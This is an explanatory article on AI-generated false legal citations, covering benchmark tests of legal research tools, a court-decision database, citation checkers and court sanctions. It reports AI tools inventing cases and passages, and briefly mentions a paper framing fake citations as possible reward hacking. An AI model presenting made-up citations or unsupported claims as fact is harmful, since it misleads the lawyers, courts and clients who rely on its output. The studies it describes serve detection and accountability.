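Magesh and colleagues tested this with 202 questions, which they registered publicly in advance so that they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular court or period, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. They ran the questions on three commercial tools and on GPT-4 without retrieval between March and May 2024, and scored the answers by hand. A fourth scorer, working only from the written rules, agreed with the original scores on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

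The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Citing a real case from the wrong jurisdiction could also count. They classed refusals as "incomplete", along with correct answers that didn't cite sources for their main claims.

| Tool | True and supported | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
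|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

The 17% for Ask Practical Law AI makes the tool look more reliable than it is, as the last column, calculated from the others, shows. The tool searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, so it often had no answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but when the two Thomson Reuters tools gave a direct answer, it wasn't significantly more trustworthy than one from GPT-4. With 202 questions, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw.

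The vendors' position depends on a narrower meaning of "hallucination". After the tests, LexisNexis released a new version and said it promised hallucination-free linked citations, "not perfection". The answer about Judge Wilgarten would arguably meet that standard, because the link led to a real case. One Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, although another had defined it as any plausible but completely false response. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. It granted access only after the release of the study's first version, which had tested Ask Practical Law AI.

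A lawyer needs to know both that a cited case exists and what it decided. In at least four of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues list, the tool stated the opposite of what the court ruled.

### What newer tests add

These results are for products from the first half of 2024. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) tested newer Westlaw and Lexis features that compare laws across all fifty states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw often reported laws that didn't exist or didn't apply, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws in the answer key.

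That test measured accuracy, not false citations, and it had weaknesses. The answer key came from government lawyers, who had missed some laws. When the researchers corrected for this, the score of STARA, a tool some of them had helped build, rose from 83% to 92%, but they didn't recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background.

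The benchmarking company Vals AI reported a more favourable result in October 2025. It gave 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four scored within four points of one another and higher than lawyers using traditional research (LawNext, *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). But *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the test did not include the market leaders.

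Errors in the newest models can be harder to see. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that had been set aside. None of these tests repeated Magesh and colleagues' scoring on the current Westlaw and Lexis tools, so those tools' hallucination rates could now be well below the earlier 17% to 33%.

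### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It covers decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and in which the court finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. In one, the court hadn't established that the brief contained any invented material, but his own checking software found at least two examples.

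The database had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the full list two days later and counted the American entries by the type of person involved:

| US entries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as experts and judges | about 20 | 1% |

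Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts usually didn't establish which tool a lawyer had used, and only 117 of the 587 entries name one. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model. Legal research products, including Westlaw, Lexis and CoCounsel, appear in some 30 to 40 of them.

The worldwide total had reached 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get. A separate British tracker, run by a barrister, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

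### Why the number of entries isn't an error rate

The number of entries in a year, $E$, depends on four things:

$$E=N\times a\times h\times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of filings, $a$ is the share written with AI, $h$ is the share of those AI-written filings that contain a hallucination, and $d$ is the share of hallucinations that a court notices and writes about. Only $h$ is the error rate, and the database doesn't include $N$, $a$ or $d$.

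Suppose a court receives 100,000 filings in a year. People use AI for 10% of them, 2% of the AI-assisted filings contain a false citation, and the court catches 10% of those, which gives 20 entries. If AI use then rises to 30%, the error rate halves to 1% and the court catches 40%, there will be 120 entries. The number of entries would rise sixfold even though AI-assisted filings had become half as likely to contain a false citation.

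Charlotin's database grew from 149 to 690 entries between June and December 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection explains the growth, because it would also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weak because a court that overlooked an invented case in 2023 wrote no decision about it, which leaves nothing for Charlotin to find now.

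New entries have since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 when Robert reported the figures in November. Charlotin mostly attributes the fall to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but a fall in entries doesn't establish a fall in $h$ either. Courts may discuss the problem less often as it becomes familiar, and errors may be shifting from invented cases to misstatements that fewer people catch.

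Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park tried to measure the rate directly, using millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid case citations after generative AI arrived. About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before it, when people made all the mistakes (Legal Theory Blog, *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations*, 2026).

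AI could still have added some false citations without a noticeable change in the overall rate. One more for every 500 citations would raise the defective share only from 6.0% to 6.2%. Sobel and his co-authors also found it very hard to tell hallucinations from human errors at scale. A perfectly formatted citation may refer to a case that doesn't exist, whereas a reader may still find the right case from one with a mistyped page number. Still, their result suggests that AI hasn't multiplied the overall rate of bad citations, despite the rapid growth of Charlotin's list.

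### Which lawyers file them

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, used the database to see which lawyers were getting caught. She took 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which a court or opposing lawyer said or suspected that AI had caused errors in a lawyer's filing. She read the court orders and looked up the firms.

Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers (Pfefferkorn, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*). Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The filings came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%, with the rest in areas such as bankruptcy and family law. The tool used was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one who was flagged in four cases within 30 days.

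Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer made mistakes at the same rate. These percentages therefore don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Comparing error rates would require the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size. Small firms do have less help with checking, and Pfefferkorn points to their heavy caseloads and lack of support staff. Her sample is also old. By Vaquill's count, the database had about five times as many entries involving US lawyers a year later.

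### How an invented case can come back

An invented case can spread further when a real document repeats it. In *Mata*, the judge attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his own decision, marked with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis copied the decision into their databases, including the full text of the fake case, and added links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days, they removed the text, added disclaimers and replaced the fake opinion with an image, according to UNC Law Library.

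Word-matching search gives more weight to rare words, and an invented case name is rare, so a search for "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" will favour pages that repeat the name. Many of those pages explain that the case is fake, but a tool that cuts pages into passages could separate the invented ruling from the warning. A model could then treat the passage as evidence, much as it would treat planted content, even though the page was written to warn people.

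Lexis and Westlaw now put a notice above decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations. By June 2026, 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw carried one. Both databases leave the false citations in the text because they are part of the court's record, but try not to link them to anything. Occasionally, a fake case has still linked to a real one with the same volume and page numbers. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a new warning symbol and planned to let users jump to the suspected citation and see what was wrong with it.

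The notices help only after someone has spotted the problem. In 2025, a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in favour of a party that seemed to have relied on AI-generated fake cases (Belanger, *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, 2025). If nobody had appealed, a real court order would have continued to support the invented law. Charlotin's list also includes an Indian judge's order that contained four fabricated cases. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that didn't exist, and the court attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a professional research service (Charlotin).

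*Varghese*, the best-known fake case, hasn't spread through the courts so far. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, and it did so as an example of the danger of false citations. *Varghese* is notorious for being fake, though, and readers would have no such warning about an obscure fake that no court has questioned.

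## How false citations are detected

A false citation can pass several checks before it fails one. According to Liu and colleagues, an American case citation may include the exact page relied on (the "pincite") and the case's later history, as well as the details described earlier. Any of these parts can be wrong.

Suppose a brief about a bicycle damaged on the Norholm ferry contains this entry, in which the case is as imaginary as the island:

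> A ferry operator is liable for any damage to a passenger's bicycle, even if the operator was not careless. It "must take reasonable care of cycles in its charge." *Pell v. Norholm Ferry Co.*, 41 Norholm Rep. 212, 218 (Norholm Ct. App. 2016).

| Check | What the reader finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A decision begins on page 212 of volume 41 | Pass |
| Do the name, number, court and date match? | It is *Pell*, decided by the appeal court in 2016 | Pass |
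| Does the quotation appear in it? | The words are on page 218 | Pass |
| Does it support the proposition? | The ferry company won because it had taken reasonable care | Fail |
| Is it still good law? | No later decision has overruled it | Pass |

The existence and matching checks need only a database record, and the quotation check needs the decision's text. To check support, someone has to read the decision and understand the argument. In this case, *Pell* contradicts the brief, although everything in the citation is correct.

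The last check needs a citator, a service that lists later decisions and shows whether any overruled the case. Lexis and Westlaw each sell one. Gao writes in *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener* that Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs the free US case-law database CourtListener, is building an open one.

Real filings often fail more than one check. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a 2026 case in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, lawyers quoted *Adcock-Ladd v. Secretary of the Treasury* on when a claim is frivolous. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that *Adcock-Ladd* is a real case, but it doesn't contain the quotation and is about how to calculate lawyers' fees.

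### Who finds them

Judges and their clerks find many false citations by looking up the cited cases. In *Daghra v. Hinkley*, a Michigan immigration case from July 2026, government lawyers cited "Taylor v. Hott". The judge looked up its volume and page and found an unrelated case about commercial arbitration. A search for the name and the quoted words found nothing, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, the court noticed that a brief contained invented quotations from the court's own earlier opinion. Jakes had also pointed out problems with the brief in his response, according to the order quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Whoever or Whatever Drafted the Briefs Signed and Filed by Blackburn*.

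When the court in *Mata v. Avianca* doubted the lawyers' cases, they submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. NDNY-FCBA's *Just Words* recounts that the judge still couldn't find one of the cases, *Varghese*, on Westlaw or Lexis, so he asked the clerk of the court that had supposedly decided it. A copy of a decision is therefore weak evidence that the case exists unless it comes from a reliable source. In *Whiting*, the court ordered the lawyers to supply a Westlaw or Lexis copy of every authority, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

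Opposing lawyers have an obvious reason to look for false citations. In *Iovino v. Michael Stapleton Associates*, the defendant listed in its brief the citations and quotations it couldn't find. Iovino's lawyers didn't reply, and the judge ordered them to explain, according to Troutman Pepper (2024). In the *Iovino Response to Show Cause Order*, Guyer, the lawyer whose *Bostock* quotation was false, denied citing fictitious cases but admitted that several citations and quotations were wrong. An opponent's failed search is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a case is fake.

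Opposing lawyers also miss false citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California appeal court discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025). The opposing lawyers seem to have learned of this from the court.

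Outside law, editors and expert reviewers are responsible for catching false references, but they often miss them too. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit by the company GPTZero that found 100 false references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, even though three to five referees had reviewed each paper. According to ACL, reviewers for its 2026 computational linguistics conference caught many non-existent references, but a later automated check, followed by human review, found more in over 100 accepted papers.

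### How automated checkers work

In 2024, Free Law Project launched a lookup service for case citations that accepts about fifty pages of text at a time (Free Law Project, 2024). A program called Eyecite finds the citations and splits them into volume, publication and page. The service then looks them up among 18.1 million citations, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. It returns the matching opinions and marks citations that are invalid or ambiguous. Comparing the returned case name with the one in the brief shows whether the name and number belong together, but neither the lookup nor the comparison shows whether the case supports the argument.

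Scholarly references are harder to process because their formats vary and many have no identifying number. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes three steps: extract the references from the paper, identify the title, authors and other parts of each reference, and match these against databases.

*CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) presents a checker that starts with any identifier in the reference, such as a DOI, a permanent code for a publication. It also searches scholarly databases by title and author, and searches the wider web only if they return no plausible match. It then compares the fields one by one, treating contradictions differently from missing information. For example, if the database record has no page numbers, the checker doesn't count that against the page numbers in the reference. It also allows for a paper having different preprint and journal dates.

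Comparing every field matters because false references often contain details from real ones. Tong and colleagues traced 252 of 423 false references to a real work. In 185 of those, only the authors were wrong, so a search by title alone would not have caught them. Checking that the identifier works isn't enough either, since İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found two false references that had the correct identifier of a real paper but altered titles and authors.

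### How accurate the checkers are

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems in 33.

| Checker | Problem references caught, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
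| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

In a much larger test by its own developers, CiteAnchor caught 378 of 467 false references and wrongly flagged 54 of 2,889 real ones. The tests used different references, so the tools can't be ranked exactly, but the difference in false alarms matters a great deal when most references are real. If 20 of 1,000 references were false, a reviewer would have to examine about 516 flagged references to find 19 false ones at RefChecker's rates, compared with about 34 to find 16 at CiteAnchor's.

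To test how well AI tools detect false legal citations, Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from briefs filed before 2022 and added some AI-written case summaries. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. More than half of the test excerpts contained an error, so a larger share of flags would probably be false alarms in ordinary filings.

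GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Part of the problem was that about a fifth of the opinions the tested systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbering.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page or case, so they did not need to find it themselves, and asked whether the text supported the claim. The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of errors when he substituted an unrelated case. When he changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37% to 61% of errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

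One altered citation led to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos instead of the page containing the quoted rule about misleading statements. GPT-5 accepted it and made up a supporting passage. In about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something that wasn't there. When Verma then instructed the models to check the quoted words and the specific claim, GPT-5's detection rate on court opinions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 11.6% to 16.9%.

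A wrong page number usually does less harm than a misstated ruling, and newer models may do better. But the test shows that models can mistake a page on the right subject for one that supports the claim. The *Pell* entry would be hard for them because the page is on the right subject and contains the quoted words.

### Why real citations get flagged

Some human typing errors look just like invented citations. Liu and colleagues' system found more than ten such errors in briefs written before ChatGPT existed, including "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin* and a volume number of 216 instead of 276. Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* explains that such mistakes are usually small, whereas finding no information at all about a case suggests that AI may have invented it. It therefore makes sense to search by case name when the citation number fails. In *Whiting*, the judges left typing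 errors and sloppy citations out of their count of fake ones.

Unpublished decisions, which courts have not selected for the printed reports, can also be hard to check because lawyers may cite them by a Westlaw or Lexis number that a free database may not recognise. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a test of a checker that uses CourtListener. Real cases with only a Westlaw number produced the same "not found" message as cases the tester had made up. The tool also rejected some real cases because the brief abbreviated their names.

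About 10% of the 27,949 distinct citations that Liu and colleagues collected from federal appeal briefs weren't in the CourtListener database. In their test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of the correct citations missing from the database, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, partly because it looked for other sources. A failed search is stronger evidence of a false citation in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001.

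Scholarly databases have gaps as well. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that database checks alone agreed with human judgements on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because they couldn't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one the databases don't cover. The organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, found that their checker flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people reviewed every submission with flagged references (ICLR, 2026).

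Giving a model more databases to search can make it flag more real references as false. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that models with search tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. With such tools, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of false references but also flagged 47.8% of real ones. They recommend flagging a reference only if several sources lack it or a record contradicts it, and sending uncertain cases to a person.

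Detection software can also misread references. İlter first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers were "phantoms", then withdrew the finding. His program had read the references from PDFs, where missing spaces and extra characters had damaged many identifiers, and it had found no citations in 16 of the papers. When he used the authors' source files and checked doubtful references by hand, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), none of which matched the original "phantoms".

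### Another chatbot's opinion, and the style of the writing

A lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT said yes and repeated the invented citation, as a transcript in the AI Incident Database shows. A different chatbot may not repeat the mistake, but unless it looks the case up, it too must rely on what it learned in training.

Tong and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving GPT-5.6 Luna the same 467 false references without any lookup. It caught 120, compared with 378 when the same model worked inside CiteAnchor. It therefore passed 74.3% of the false references, along with 98.1% of the real ones. If 2% of references are false, the chance that one is false after the chatbot has approved it is

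$$\frac{0.02\times0.743}{0.02\times0.743+0.98\times0.981}\approx 0.015$$

The approval reduces the risk only from 2% to about 1.5%. CiteAnchor's approval would reduce it to about 0.4%.

Some models are much better than others at detecting false references from memory. In Kim and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of false references without searching, though it also flagged 16.1% of real ones. Most of the real references were to papers from major machine learning conferences, which the model may well have seen in training, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle an obscure court ruling. A chatbot that can search is more useful, provided the user opens the record it finds.

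Badalova and Mayr point out that software for detecting AI-written style doesn't check whether a reference exists or whether its details are correct. It can miss an invented case that a lawyer pasted into their own writing, and it can flag an AI-written brief that cites only real cases. ICLR checked papers for both AI-written text and false references, but rejected papers for false references only after people had confirmed that the references were false.

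### How much a spot check misses

Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is

$$1-0.98^{30}\approx 0.45$$

A low error rate per citation can therefore leave nearly half of such briefs with a false one.

Now suppose 3 of the 30 are false and a reader checks 5 at random. The reader misses all three if all 5 come from the 27 good citations, which has a probability of

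$$\frac{\binom{27}{5}}{\binom{30}{5}}=\frac{80{,}730}{142{,}506}\approx 0.57$$

The reader would more likely than not find nothing wrong with a brief in which a tenth of the citations are false.

| Citations checked, of 30 | Chance of missing all three false ones | Chance of missing the only false one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 83% |
| 10 | 28% | 67% |
| 15 | 11% | 50% |
| 20 | 3% | 33% |

The first calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster, perhaps because some authors rely on AI more or check less. If İlter's 13 fabricated references had been spread at random, about 11 of the 50 papers would have contained at least one. Only 4 did, and 2 of those contained 11 of the 13. Clustering puts more false citations in fewer documents. Even so, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that most affected papers at computational linguistics conferences had only a few false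 references among the genuine ones, which is when a spot check works worst.

Finding one false citation in a spot check is a good reason to check the whole list, and the list is worth checking further even if the spot check finds none. Using a database to check that every citation exists and that its details match is quick, which leaves people more time to investigate the failures and read the sources. Reading the sources is necessary because the 57% figure holds only if the reader recognises a false citation on sight. Someone who only confirmed that each case exists would approve *Pell* even after checking all 30.

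## How courts sanction unverified AI citations

Courts impose sanctions, or penalties for misconduct, on lawyers who file citations that nobody checked. They rarely punish lawyers for using AI itself, and they can impose sanctions without establishing where the citations came from. LawNext notes that the judges in *Whiting v. City of Athens* never expressly found that the lawyers had used AI. The judges still imposed one of the heaviest sanctions that an American court has ordered over false citations.

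### The powers courts use

US federal trial courts usually sanction unverified AI citations under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims. Someone who cites an invented case without looking it up has not made that inquiry. Carelessness can be enough for a sanction, although some courts require bad faith when the judge raises the problem without a motion from the other side. The penalty must be no more than is needed to deter the signer and others in a similar position.

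Appeal courts have a narrower rule, Rule 38, which lets them make the person behind a frivolous appeal pay the opponent's legal fees and up to double the opponent's costs. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) explained that an appeal can be frivolous because of how the lawyers argue it, even if honest arguments might have won. Rule 38 doesn't allow fines, so the court imposed them under its inherent power, the authority judges have to protect their proceedings without a written rule. That power also covers disqualification and much else, but in the Sixth Circuit it requires bad faith or something close to it. The judges inferred an improper purpose from the attempt to win with law that didn't exist, and noted that the lawyers had refused to explain themselves.

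American litigants normally pay their own lawyers, whoever wins. But judges can order the lawyer at fault to pay what the other side spent dealing with the false citations, which is called fee shifting. These fees often far exceed the fine.

Lawyers also have professional duties of competence, candour and supervision, which state bars enforce with penalties up to disbarment. The American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*, the amount of checking lawyers must do under the opinion depends on the tool and the task, but they must carefully review anything they submit to a court.

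### Mata v. Avianca and the order to explain

*Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case over decisions invented by ChatGPT, followed the usual sequence. The airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find several of the cases. The judge, Kevin Castel, asked the plaintiff's lawyers for copies, and they submitted more text that ChatGPT had invented. He then issued an order to show cause, which instructs someone to explain why the court shouldn't penalise them. After a hearing, he fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the six judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

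The lawyers' answers to the court hurt them more than the original brief did. According to Vaquill, Castel based his finding of bad faith on "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. One lawyer kept changing his account of when and why he had used ChatGPT. Castel wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when the airline first raised it.

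Judges have since begun asking more precise questions. In *Whiting*, they told the lawyers to say who wrote the briefs, whether AI was involved and how anyone had checked the citations. Other judges ask for copies of the cited authorities before deciding whether to take further action. In *Lipe v. Albuquerque Public Schools* (2025), the court ordered copies and then scheduled a hearing. Three days before the hearing, the plaintiff's lawyer filed a "clarification" that called the errors inadvertent.

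A judge may also wait before ordering lawyers to explain faulty citations. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a company's lawyers had misquoted authorities, relied on unsuitable ones or cited them for things they didn't say. The judge began drafting an order to show cause but held it back to see whether the other side would use false citations too. The other side didn't, and it pointed out one of the false quotations.

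### Ayinde and the English approach

English courts can issue a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers personally pay costs caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. Judges can also refer a lawyer to a professional regulator. Contempt of court, which can lead to prison, is much harder to establish because the lawyer must have knowingly put false material before the court and intended to interfere with justice.

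All three came up in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), in which a homeless man challenged a London council's failure to house him. His very junior barrister cited five cases that didn't exist. When the council's lawyers asked about them, her side dismissed the errors as minor. One judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs, and two senior judges then considered contempt.

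The judges concluded that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings because she had either knowingly cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. They chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was inexperienced and questions about her supervision remained unanswered, but they referred her to the regulator. They warned other lawyers not to treat this leniency as a precedent.

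The judges decided a second case at the same time, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. Of the 45 citations submitted for the claimant, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The solicitor hadn't known the citations were false, so this wasn't contempt, but he too was referred to his regulator. The judges said that written guidance on AI wasn't enough and that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers had to make sure their lawyers followed it.

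### Five American cases from 2026

*Whiting* began with a dispute over a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, and grew into three appeals, in which the judges counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The lawyers responsible, Van Irion and Russ Egli, responded to the order to show cause by arguing that it was void because a clerk had signed it and accusing the court of harassment.

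In March, the court fined them $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the other side's full legal fees for all three appeals, plus double costs. Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the total above $100,000. Both men already had a record of dishonesty towards courts, and Irion had been serving a five-year suspension from a federal trial court since August 2025. The judges didn't penalise Whiting, because they had no evidence that he took part.

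Three weeks later, the same appeals court decided *United States v. Farris* (2026). A trial court had appointed Steven Howe, at public expense, to defend a man who pleaded guilty to drug offences, and the appeals court let him stay on to challenge the sentence. The first sign of AI use in his brief was its file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", which referred to Thomson Reuters' AI tool for lawyers. The brief contained three false quotations attributed to real authorities and misstated two rulings, one of which had gone the opposite way. Howe admitted all of this. A staff member had uploaded the court documents to CoCounsel, and Howe had worked on the resulting draft for six hours without properly checking the citations.

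The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline, but didn't fine him. It rejected any suggestion that citing real cases excused false quotations, and cited Magesh and colleagues' tests of legal research tools as a warning about trusted suppliers. Oregon's appeal court later cited *Farris* for the same reason.

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family fight over an Oregon winery, led to a larger bill. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer, filed three briefs with 15 invented cases and eight false quotations from real authorities. The defendants identified the first two invented cases in April 2025, but his next brief contained six more. When they threatened to seek sanctions, Brigandi refused to agree to any. He filed new versions only after they had asked the court for sanctions. These left out the invented cases and false quotations but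 kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up.

Clarke struck out the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. He fined Brigandi $15,500 in December 2025, and in March 2026 he set the defendants' fees at $94,704.38, for a total of $110,204.38. By June, Brigandi hadn't paid the fine, and Clarke ordered him to explain why he shouldn't be held in contempt. In July, Brigandi asked the court to cancel the sanctions and said he had never used AI. According to Vaquill, the judge had found it likely that one of the plaintiffs, Joanne Couvrette, used AI to draft the briefs.

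Nebraska suspended the lawyer Greg Lake from practice over false citations. A suspension can be worse than a large fine, because the lawyer loses income and has to hand over clients' cases.

In the fifth case, both sides cited cases that didn't exist. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, had sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, in a dispute over legal fees. FindLaw reports that invented citations appeared in two of the city's filings and one of his, and that all four lawyers had signed them. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four from the case in June 2026, so both clients had to find new lawyers. Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026) adds that she fined them a total of $8,000 and barred the two from outside Mississippi from practising in her court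 for two years.

### What raises or lowers the penalty

Oregon's appeal court has come closest to a fixed tariff. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*, the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) charged a lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. With $c$ fabricated citations and $m$ false quotations or statements, the fine is

$$F=500c+1000m$$

It makes sense to charge more for a false statement of law, because it is harder to detect than an invented case. Clarke adopted the tariff in *Couvrette*, and in March 2026 the Oregon court applied it in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* to a brief with nearly the same number of errors, so the two cases can be compared unusually closely.

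| | *Doiban* | *Couvrette* |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | At least 15 | 15 |
| False quotations | At least 9 | 8 |
| Fine under the tariff | $16,500 | $15,500 |
| Lawyer's response | Detailed explanation and new office procedures | Deleted the citations but kept the unsupported law |
| Fine imposed | $10,000 | $15,500 |
| Other consequences | Replacement brief allowed, on conditions | $94,704.38 in fees, briefs struck out, claims dismissed |

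Candour probably explains much of the difference in outcomes, which the number of errors can't explain, though the Oregon court also considered that the lawyer in *Doiban* had responded before the tariff existed. *Couvrette* also involved three briefs, a warning from the other side and months of extra work for the defendants.

Other courts have said that a lack of candour led to a harsher sanction. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction and said it would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it and said the sanction was severe because they had repeatedly lacked candour. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the judges wrote that there is "no upside" to denying AI use or calling a hallucination a typing error. The decision is binding precedent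 in the circuit.

Admitting to fake citations doesn't always save a lawyer from a penalty. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, the lawyer who drafted the motions withdrew them promptly and his side paid the opponent's fees, but the judge still fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two colleagues who had signed the motions paid $1,000 each. By contrast, NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a firm in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* that satisfied the court by admitting to its fake citations and taking corrective steps on its own initiative. That case involved two fake citations, compared with eight in *Wadsworth*.

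Courts weigh repeated false citations heavily against people because the repetition shows that a warning didn't work. The Oregon Supreme Court dismissed one petition after the plaintiffs answered its order within 12 hours with a declaration citing at least four more non-existent cases, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

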